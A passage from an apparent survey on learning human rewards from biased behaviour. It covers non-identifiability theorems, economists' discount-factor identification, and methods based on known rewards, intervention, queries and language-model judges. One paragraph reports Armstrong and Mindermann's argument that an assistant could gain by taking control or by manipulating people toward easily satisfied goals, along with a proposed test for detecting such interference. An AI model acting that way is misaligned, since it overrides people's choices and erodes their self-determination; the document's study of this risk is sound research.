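Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want money and expect her cards to win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites, and calling is rational in both cases.

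Knowing how Alice reasons would answer the question, because she reasons from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other. However, to identify her reasoning from her brain activity, an observer would have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. In ordinary life we might wait to see what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

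### When the learner knows the planner

Even a learner given the exact planner may be unable to infer what is best for the person. Skalse and Abate consider someone who discounts non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically. The learner is given unlimited data, the discount function, the amount of noise and whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

Since Boltzmann choices depend only on differences between action values, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, for some function Φ of the state:

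Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the action values that the naive or sophisticated planner computes from the two reward functions. The equation extends the potential shaping described earlier to non-exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function and any Φ, a second reward function satisfies the equation, and they construct it by working backwards from the last step. An observer can therefore infer from behaviour how much better one action is than another for that planner, but nothing more about the reward. Skalse and Abate leave the exact result for resolute planners open.

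In the gym example with k = 1, a reward one step away gets half weight. Suppose we add 20 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 40 from the reward for each option at the gym. When the person is deciding whether to buy, the changes cancel, because 20 − 40/2 = 0. At the gym, both options are worse by 40, so the choice between them stays the same.

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
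|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Total for buying, exercising and enjoying, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same total, exponential with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −7.1 |

The altered reward describes someone who gets a thrill from signing up and then resents being a member. A naive person behaves identically under both reward functions, and so does a sophisticated one.

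Suppose an assistant discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 so that its advice is free of preference reversals. The best plan is to join and exercise under the original reward, but to go home without joining under the altered one. The assistant could not learn which plan to recommend by watching this person, however long it watched.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every task. They call a state *controllable* if it isn't the end of the task and the person can change the probability of reaching it by choosing a different action in some state. Being a gym member is controllable, and so is the driver's frozen morning. If a task always ends within a fixed number of steps and has at least one controllable state, then every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless:

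d(1) / d(0) = γ

Here d(t) is the weight the person gives to a reward t steps away, and γ is the assistant's discount factor. The first discount ratio, d(1)/d(0), is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter and b times the person's own discount factor for a present-biased one. In the gym example, this ratio is 0.5. An assistant with γ = 0.5 would value joining and exercising at −1.5 under both reward functions, so it would give the same advice under either one.

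A matching first ratio isn't always enough to avoid this ambiguity. Adding 10 to an immediate option and 30 to one that pays two steps later doesn't change the hyperbolic discounter's choice between them, because it values the delayed 30 at 30/3 = 10. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 values the 30 at only 7.5, so its choice could change. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two discount functions differ at any delay the task could include, the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment.

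These theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. In the gym example, the extra thrill from signing up has to exceed about 11 before the advice changes, so a learner that could rule out a thrill that strong would give the right advice.

The problem also arises for people with consistent preferences. If someone discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5, their behaviour may not reveal the best policy for γ = 0.9. An assistant could plan with that person's own discount factor, but it has no equally easy option for a hyperbolic discounter, because a plan that suits the person's preferences today may not suit their preferences tomorrow.

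### Discount factors in economics

Economists had already found that choices don't determine the discount factor. John Rust proved in 1994 that the models economists use for sequences of choices are not identifiable in general. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that the economist has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the private terms in random utility, and the present and future value of one reference action. For every combination of these, exactly one set of remaining rewards fits the choices perfectly.

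Even a discount factor of zero can fit the observed choices. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the observation that anyone who plans ahead behaves just like someone who ignores the future but has suitable immediate rewards. Rawat and Rust give a formula for rewards that always fit: the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability. For a driver who covers the windscreen on 73% of nights, the rewards are −0.31 for covering it and −1.31 for leaving it bare. With these rewards, every state has a value of ln 1 = 0 in the economists' version of the Bellman equation, so the future does not affect the choice.

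These rewards fit the old data perfectly but, like a cloned policy, fail when circumstances change. In the milder town, they still predict that the driver will cover the glass on 73% of nights, while the original rewards predict about 10%.

If the discount factor and the transitions are known, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Economists therefore often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95 (Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). Another approach is to find something that changes a choice's future consequences but not its immediate reward. One study of games consoles used changes in the expected quality of future games.

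The economist could likewise infer the driver's discount factor, γ, from responses to weather forecasts, but only with prior knowledge of how bad the bus is. Suppose the driver has β = 1 and covers the glass on 73% of nights when the forecast chance of frost is 50%, but on 27% when it is 25%. The log-odds of covering fall by 2, which must equal 0.25 × γ × the penalty for scraping, so γ times the penalty is 8. The driver's choices in the morning show only that scraping is better than the bus by 2. If the bus is worth −12, the penalty for scraping is 10 and γ is 0.8. If the bus is worth −24, the penalty is 22 and γ is about 0.36.

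Abbring and Daljord analyse this approach with the rewards of a reference action fixed in advance. They prove that it generally narrows the discount factor to a few possible values. It does not always leave just one, although researchers had commonly assumed that it did. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that an assumption about the shape of rewards, for example that they always rise with some quantity, can be enough to identify the discount factor.

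Changes in behaviour over time are another source of information. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers a firm that can repair a machine while its contract runs down. Repairs cost the same throughout, but their future benefit changes. With data from two dates, any discount factor between 0 and 1 fits. In an example where the machine is either in good condition or worn, a third date is enough to recover the true discount factor of 0.80.

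This works only if the rewards stay constant and the firm's choices change. It can also require a lot of data. In one set of simulations with a true discount factor of 0.8, Liu and Lin's estimates still had a typical error of 0.055 after a million simulated histories.

Similar methods can measure present bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that changes in choices over time can determine both b and γ when the task has a fixed end. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that restrictions on rewards usually identify both factors too, but that estimating them precisely is difficult. Both results assume that people are sophisticated, but the experiments described earlier give conflicting evidence on how far people foresee their own present bias.

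### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these methods assume that the person has a reward function. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned a similar assumption in behavioural economics. They argued that behavioural economists often picture a person as an *inner rational agent*, with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. On this view, correcting a bias means working out what the inner agent would choose.

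Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Someone in a cafeteria may take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They may not have reasoned badly or lacked information either time, in which case correcting their errors won't reveal which they really prefer.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without assuming an inner agent. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The present-biased driver would cover the windscreen if asked at lunchtime but leaves it bare at bedtime, so by this standard neither option is better.

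An economist can get a ranking by discarding some of the choices, for instance because the person misunderstood the options. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from outside the choices. If the driver always underestimates frost and the economist has no such evidence, bare glass ranks as better by this standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if there were a true reward, but some of their evidence supports those who doubt that one exists. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any account of someone's biases also reflects the background of the person giving it. Asking people to identify their own biases doesn't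 avoid this, because their answers can depend on how the question is asked.

The case for an underlying preference is probably stronger for false beliefs than for present bias. People are usually glad to have false beliefs corrected, but with present bias it is less clear that the lunchtime preference should count for more than the bedtime one.

An assistant that models someone as irrational will calculate that their choices yield less reward than the best policy, and that it could do better by taking control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that can influence people may also gain by changing what they do. If it assigns even a small probability to the possibility that people's choices still reflect what they want after they have been manipulated, it may steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. Manipulative advertising has a similar effect when a seller takes the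 resulting sales as proof that people like the product.

To detect whether an assistant is interfering with a person, Armstrong and Mindermann propose checking whether its actions lead the person to behave in ways that score poorly on the person's original reward function. This test has no natural baseline, so it also counts leaving an irrational person alone as interference. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet include a concept of self-determination.

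## Extra information that separates a bias from a preference

The impossibility results apply to a learner that observes only a person's choices. Someone building an assistant usually knows more. They may know what the person was trying to do on some occasions, or roughly how good the person is at the task. They can also change the situation, ask the person, or have a judge decide what counts as a mistake. All of these depend on assumptions about people that may be false.

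### Tasks with known rewards

Suppose a hire company charges a driver $3 each time they use a windscreen cover and $10 each time they scrape off ice, and the driver still leaves the windscreen uncovered every night. A learner given these charges can attribute the uncovered windscreen to an error in the driver's planning. It can then allow for the same error when it uses the driver's behaviour with their own car to infer how much they mind scraping. This works only if the driver cares only about the charges with the hire car and plans in the same way for both cars.

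Shah and colleagues tried this idea in 2019, using a planner learned from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and compared two methods:

- **Known rewards.** The learner knows the rewards for some tasks and trains a planner to turn those rewards into the recorded behaviour. It then fixes the planner and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour on the other tasks.
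- **Near-optimality.** The learner knows no rewards but assumes that people choose fairly well. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated perfect choosers, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

The planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers perform approximate Bellman updates. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the learner can compute how a small change in the planner or the reward would alter the predicted behaviour.

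Shah and colleagues tested both methods on six types of simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One type chose perfectly. The others had a short planning horizon, discounted hyperbolically (naively or with foresight), or were over- or underconfident about the likeliest outcome. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise and supplied 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The table averages the scores over the six types.

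| The learner's planner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choosers | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational choosers | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, no bias assumed | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner helped on average, but mainly because the learner didn't have to know in advance whether people were noisy. For people without noise, assuming perfect choice worked just as well. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the known-rewards method scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption scored 75 to 77%.

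The neural planner was also inaccurate. With perfect demonstrators, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of adapting to biases. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for every type of biased demonstrator without noise, even though it assumed no bias.

The near-optimality method failed almost completely without its initial training on perfect choosers, scoring only 2.6%. Yet it predicted behaviour on rearranged grids better without that training than with it, getting 72% of perfect demonstrators' moves right instead of 64%. One would expect this from the impossibility results.

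Shah and colleagues hoped that better neural planners would make the approach practical. Several later methods do not learn a planner. The Boltzmann policy distribution allows for persistent errors of any kind, and IRLEED gives each demonstrator a separate deviation from a shared reward.

### Limits on how badly people do

A learner can also do without a model of the planner if it knows how badly each person might be doing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a limit ε_k on each demonstrator's shortfall. The learner keeps every reward function r that satisfies this condition for every demonstrator k:

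best possible total under r − demonstrator k's total under r ≤ ε_k

Suppose two drivers dislike scraping equally, and call the penalty for it x. With frost every other night, covering the glass is worth −3 a night and leaving it bare is worth −0.4x. One driver always leaves it bare and loses at most 1 a night compared with the better option, so x is at most 10. The other always covers it and loses at most 0.2, so x is at least 7. These bounds hold whether the drivers' errors come from optimism, impatience or chance. The learner still can't be sure which driver is right, because covering is the better option only if x is above 7.5.

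Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues also prove that the learner can sometimes narrow the set to rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This requires the demonstrators, between them, to rule out all the other rewards.

They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal. This gap fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because most of the pooled data came from demonstrators who didn't know the right action at the portal in front of them.

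In a second test, five demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on data from all five demonstrators preferred a correct answer to a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The approach's weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. A reward that is the same for every action always remains possible, since nobody can make a mistake under it. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor. If the limits are unknown, they suggest tuning them by trial and error.

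The twenty demonstrators also succeeded because each portal had someone who knew how to use it. If they had all overlooked the same portal, their behaviour would have shown no sign of it.

### Consequences that come later

As the last section explained, an economist can learn about a driver's discounting from how the driver responds to weather forecasts. This relies on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that a forecast changes the driver's future rewards but not the present ones. Under this assumption, the response shows how much weight the driver gives to the next morning.

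A present-biased driver with b = 0.7 and γ = 0.8 gives the next morning a weight of b × γ = 0.56. A consistent driver with γ = 0.56 would respond in the same way. To tell them apart, an economist needs a second source of variation that affects the morning after next, which the present-biased driver gives a weight of b × γ² = 0.448. Dividing the second weight by the first gives γ = 0.8, and so b = 0.7.

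Small errors can spoil this calculation. If the first estimate is 5% too high and the second 5% too low, the economist gets γ = 0.72 and b = 0.81. If the errors are reversed, the economist gets γ = 0.88 and b = 0.60. The product b × γ varies much less, from 0.53 to 0.59. Abbring and colleagues find the same pattern in a full model of sequential choice. They can estimate the product precisely, but each factor much less precisely, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects on behaviour.

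A well-known application is *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010; journal version 2015), which examines why many women don't have mammograms. Besides b and γ, the model includes how present-biased a woman expects to be in future, which measures how naive she is. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

They also claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost any dataset the model could generate would determine all its parameters. *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019; published in the *International Economic Review* in 2020) showed that the proof doesn't establish this.

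The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. Almost every conceivable dataset is then inconsistent with the model, whatever the parameters. The datasets that the model can generate are rare exceptions, which the theorem used in the proof does not cover. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three measurements, each equal to the sum of the same two unknown numbers. This gives three equations in two unknowns, but the data determine only the sum.

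The mammography findings may still be right despite the comment. Abbring and colleagues prove that for sophisticated people, two suitable exclusion restrictions generally leave only a finite number of possible pairs of b and γ. They think Fang and Wang's model may be identifiable too. But their proof does not readily extend to naive people, and the mammography study set out partly to measure naivety.

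Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly, for example through *commitment devices*. A driver might give a neighbour $20 at lunchtime, which the neighbour returns only if the windscreen is covered by morning. This brings no immediate reward and restricts what the driver can comfortably do at bedtime, so a consistent person would have little reason to do it. But a naive person wouldn't do it either, because they expect to cover the windscreen anyway.

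### Making people fail on purpose

An observer can also intervene in what happens to a person. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, such as a commuter whose routes are sometimes quick and sometimes slow. The commuter uses *Thompson sampling*, which means that before each choice they draw a plausible success rate for each route from their current beliefs and pick the route with the highest. They update their beliefs correctly, but may misperceive whether a journey was quick or slow. The observer sees which routes they take but not how the journeys turn out.

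The simplest bias is fixed. The commuter perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. A route that really succeeds at a rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate:

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, a route that is quick 60% of the time seems quick 51% of the time, and one that is quick 20% of the time seems quick 27% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this commuter behaves exactly like an unbiased commuter whose routes are actually quick at the perceived rates ν, if both start with the same beliefs. Both perceive quick and slow trips with the same probabilities, so they form the same beliefs and are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices.

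Watching the commuter for longer never changes the odds that they are biased. The bias can even reverse the apparent order of the routes. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the quickest route seems the slowest, so the commuter looks like an unbiased person in a city where that route really is the slowest. In simulations of up to 800 choices, several statistical methods identified the biased person 50% of the time, no better than chance.

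The result depends on the observer not knowing how the journeys turn out. In the same simulations, an observer who could see the outcomes learned to tell the two apart. A navigation app with traffic data for the whole city would therefore avoid much of this problem.

*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In the model, a confirmation-biased commuter always notices a success. They recognise a failure with a probability of at most:

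C × (1 − expected success rate)^p, where p is above 1

As the commuter grows more confident in a route, they become less likely to notice when it fails. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the starting beliefs, the commuter has some chance of taking an inferior route forever. In a simulation with four options, 46% of biased people got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. Compared with always choosing the best option, biased people had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people after 1,000 rounds. It is an open question whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

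An observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person loses confidence in the option and switches, while a biased person barely notices the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures is enough to identify the bias from the next choice at any chosen error rate, provided the person starts out confident enough for that rate.

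Their formula guaranteed an error rate of at most 10% after 260 failures. In simulations, 16 failures were enough to reach 95% accuracy when the person had to keep choosing the same option. When the person could choose freely and the observer interfered only with that option, the test took 27 rounds but imposed only 9.6 failures on an unbiased person.

These figures come from an extreme bias. The simulated people expected the option to succeed five times out of six, and with C = 0.01 and p = 2 they would notice about one failure in 3,600. With C = 4, they would notice one failure in nine at first. In that case the free-choice test failed to reach its target within 600 rounds, while the forced version still worked after about 24 rounds.

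There are no human data to compare with this, but Biechy and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen3-4B, in the role of the user. It reported at most 35% of failures as successes, a much milder bias than those the test detected well.

Forced failures don't expose every fixed bias. For example, a commuter who overlooks half of their quick journeys but never mistakes a slow one for a quick one (v = 0) perceives every forced delay correctly, as an unbiased person would, so the delays don't reveal the bias. If v is above 0, the biased commuter will sometimes perceive a forced delay as a quick journey and so will no longer exactly match an unbiased person. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reliably identify such a bias.

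The test also burdens the people it is meant for. To establish that a commuter is unbiased, a navigation app would have to send them into about ten traffic jams. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and think developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with the person's consent, using evidence the person can check.

A commuter may also stay on a bad route out of habit or because they like the view. The model doesn't include such commuters, so the test would wrongly classify them as biased.

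### Asking for another demonstration

Asking people about a possible oversight is easier than making them fail. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm to teach it to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright each time, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy watching the cup.

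Merker and colleagues give the person a separate rationality parameter β_i for each feature of the task:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × φ_i(path))

Here φ_i(path) measures feature i along the path, such as distance from the laptop. θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how reliably they attend to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product β_iθ_i. If β_i is zero, the person behaves the same way however much they care about the feature.

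The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and compares that variation with the variation among simulated people who did or did not attend to each feature. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names a feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When combining these with the originals, it gives the named feature a high β_i in the new demonstrations and a low one in the originals, and does the opposite for the other features.

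In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. All of them knew the robot should keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, they either got no guidance, watched the robot's current attempt, or were told which feature it was unsure about.

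| Guidance | Change in reward recovered (full scale is 1) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's attempt | −0.016 |
| Hearing which feature was uncertain | +0.021 |

Explanations gave significantly better results, but the effect was small and came mainly from the weighting. Without the special values of β_i, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The main benefit of asking may therefore be the information about what the person was paying attention to. The explanations did not measurably reduce people's workload, and participants liked watching the robot's attempt just as much.

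The study gave the robot the correct feature to name, so it did not test whether the robot could find the gap by itself with real people. It also couldn't test whether the method can detect indifference to a feature, because participants had been told that all four features mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

This approach suits inattention, which people can correct once they notice it. But a driver who underestimates how often frost comes could think hard about it and still leave the windscreen uncovered.

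### Letting a language model judge what is an error

When a developer has only recorded comparisons and can't go back to the people who made them, an outside judge could still recognise some of the errors. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

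Horter and colleagues use a language model to look for such errors when training a reward model. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (threshold − D)))

For example, with a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. Someone who answers the Linda question correctly therefore keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

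A lower β makes a comparison count for less. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer. The reward model will score the unbiased answer higher if its label has a β more than three times that of each biased label. In the example, the ratio is about 20. With a single β for the whole dataset, the biased answer would score higher.

Horter and colleagues used two datasets. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, written with the help of a psychologist and a medical data expert. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases left after they removed questions about stereotyping. The labels were artificial, and by default three in four favoured the biased answer. The table compares the results for β = 1, given earlier, with those using the judge. It shows how often Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer on CogBias after training. Before training, it did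 so 42.4% of the time.

| Labels favouring the biased answer | β = 1 for every comparison | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the adjusted model gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed values of β. This was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not significant. The method also raised a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Performance on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

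The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which picked out the more biased of two answers 98% of the time. On CogBias, it was a version of Mistral-7B, which did so 82% of the time. For the 21 biases that the Mistral judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with β = 1. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make the results worse, but with β = 1 the share was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall.

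A judge that shares the bias could strengthen it by giving a low β to the sensible choices and a high β to the biased ones. In the example with three biased labels and one unbiased label, the initial pull towards the biased answer would be 60 times as strong as the pull the other way, instead of three times. This is a realistic risk because language models pick up many human biases in training. Horter and colleagues found that the adjustment still did more good than harm when the judge was 57% accurate, but the errors they tested were random and so partly cancelled out, unlike errors from a shared bias.

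They did correct for systematic mistakes in one way. For each bias, they compared the judge's scores with 20 examples whose right answers they knew, and reversed the scores if they tended to be the opposite of those answers. This took about 580 right answers in total, which is few relative to the size of the dataset. It suggests that a developer could detect a shared bias from relatively few examples, if somebody knows the right answers.

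The Linda question has a logically correct answer. Preferences about time and risk are harder to judge because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That research shows that some people reverse their preferences as rewards get closer, but not which of the two choices is the error. A developer would have to decide that before asking a language model to look for the error.
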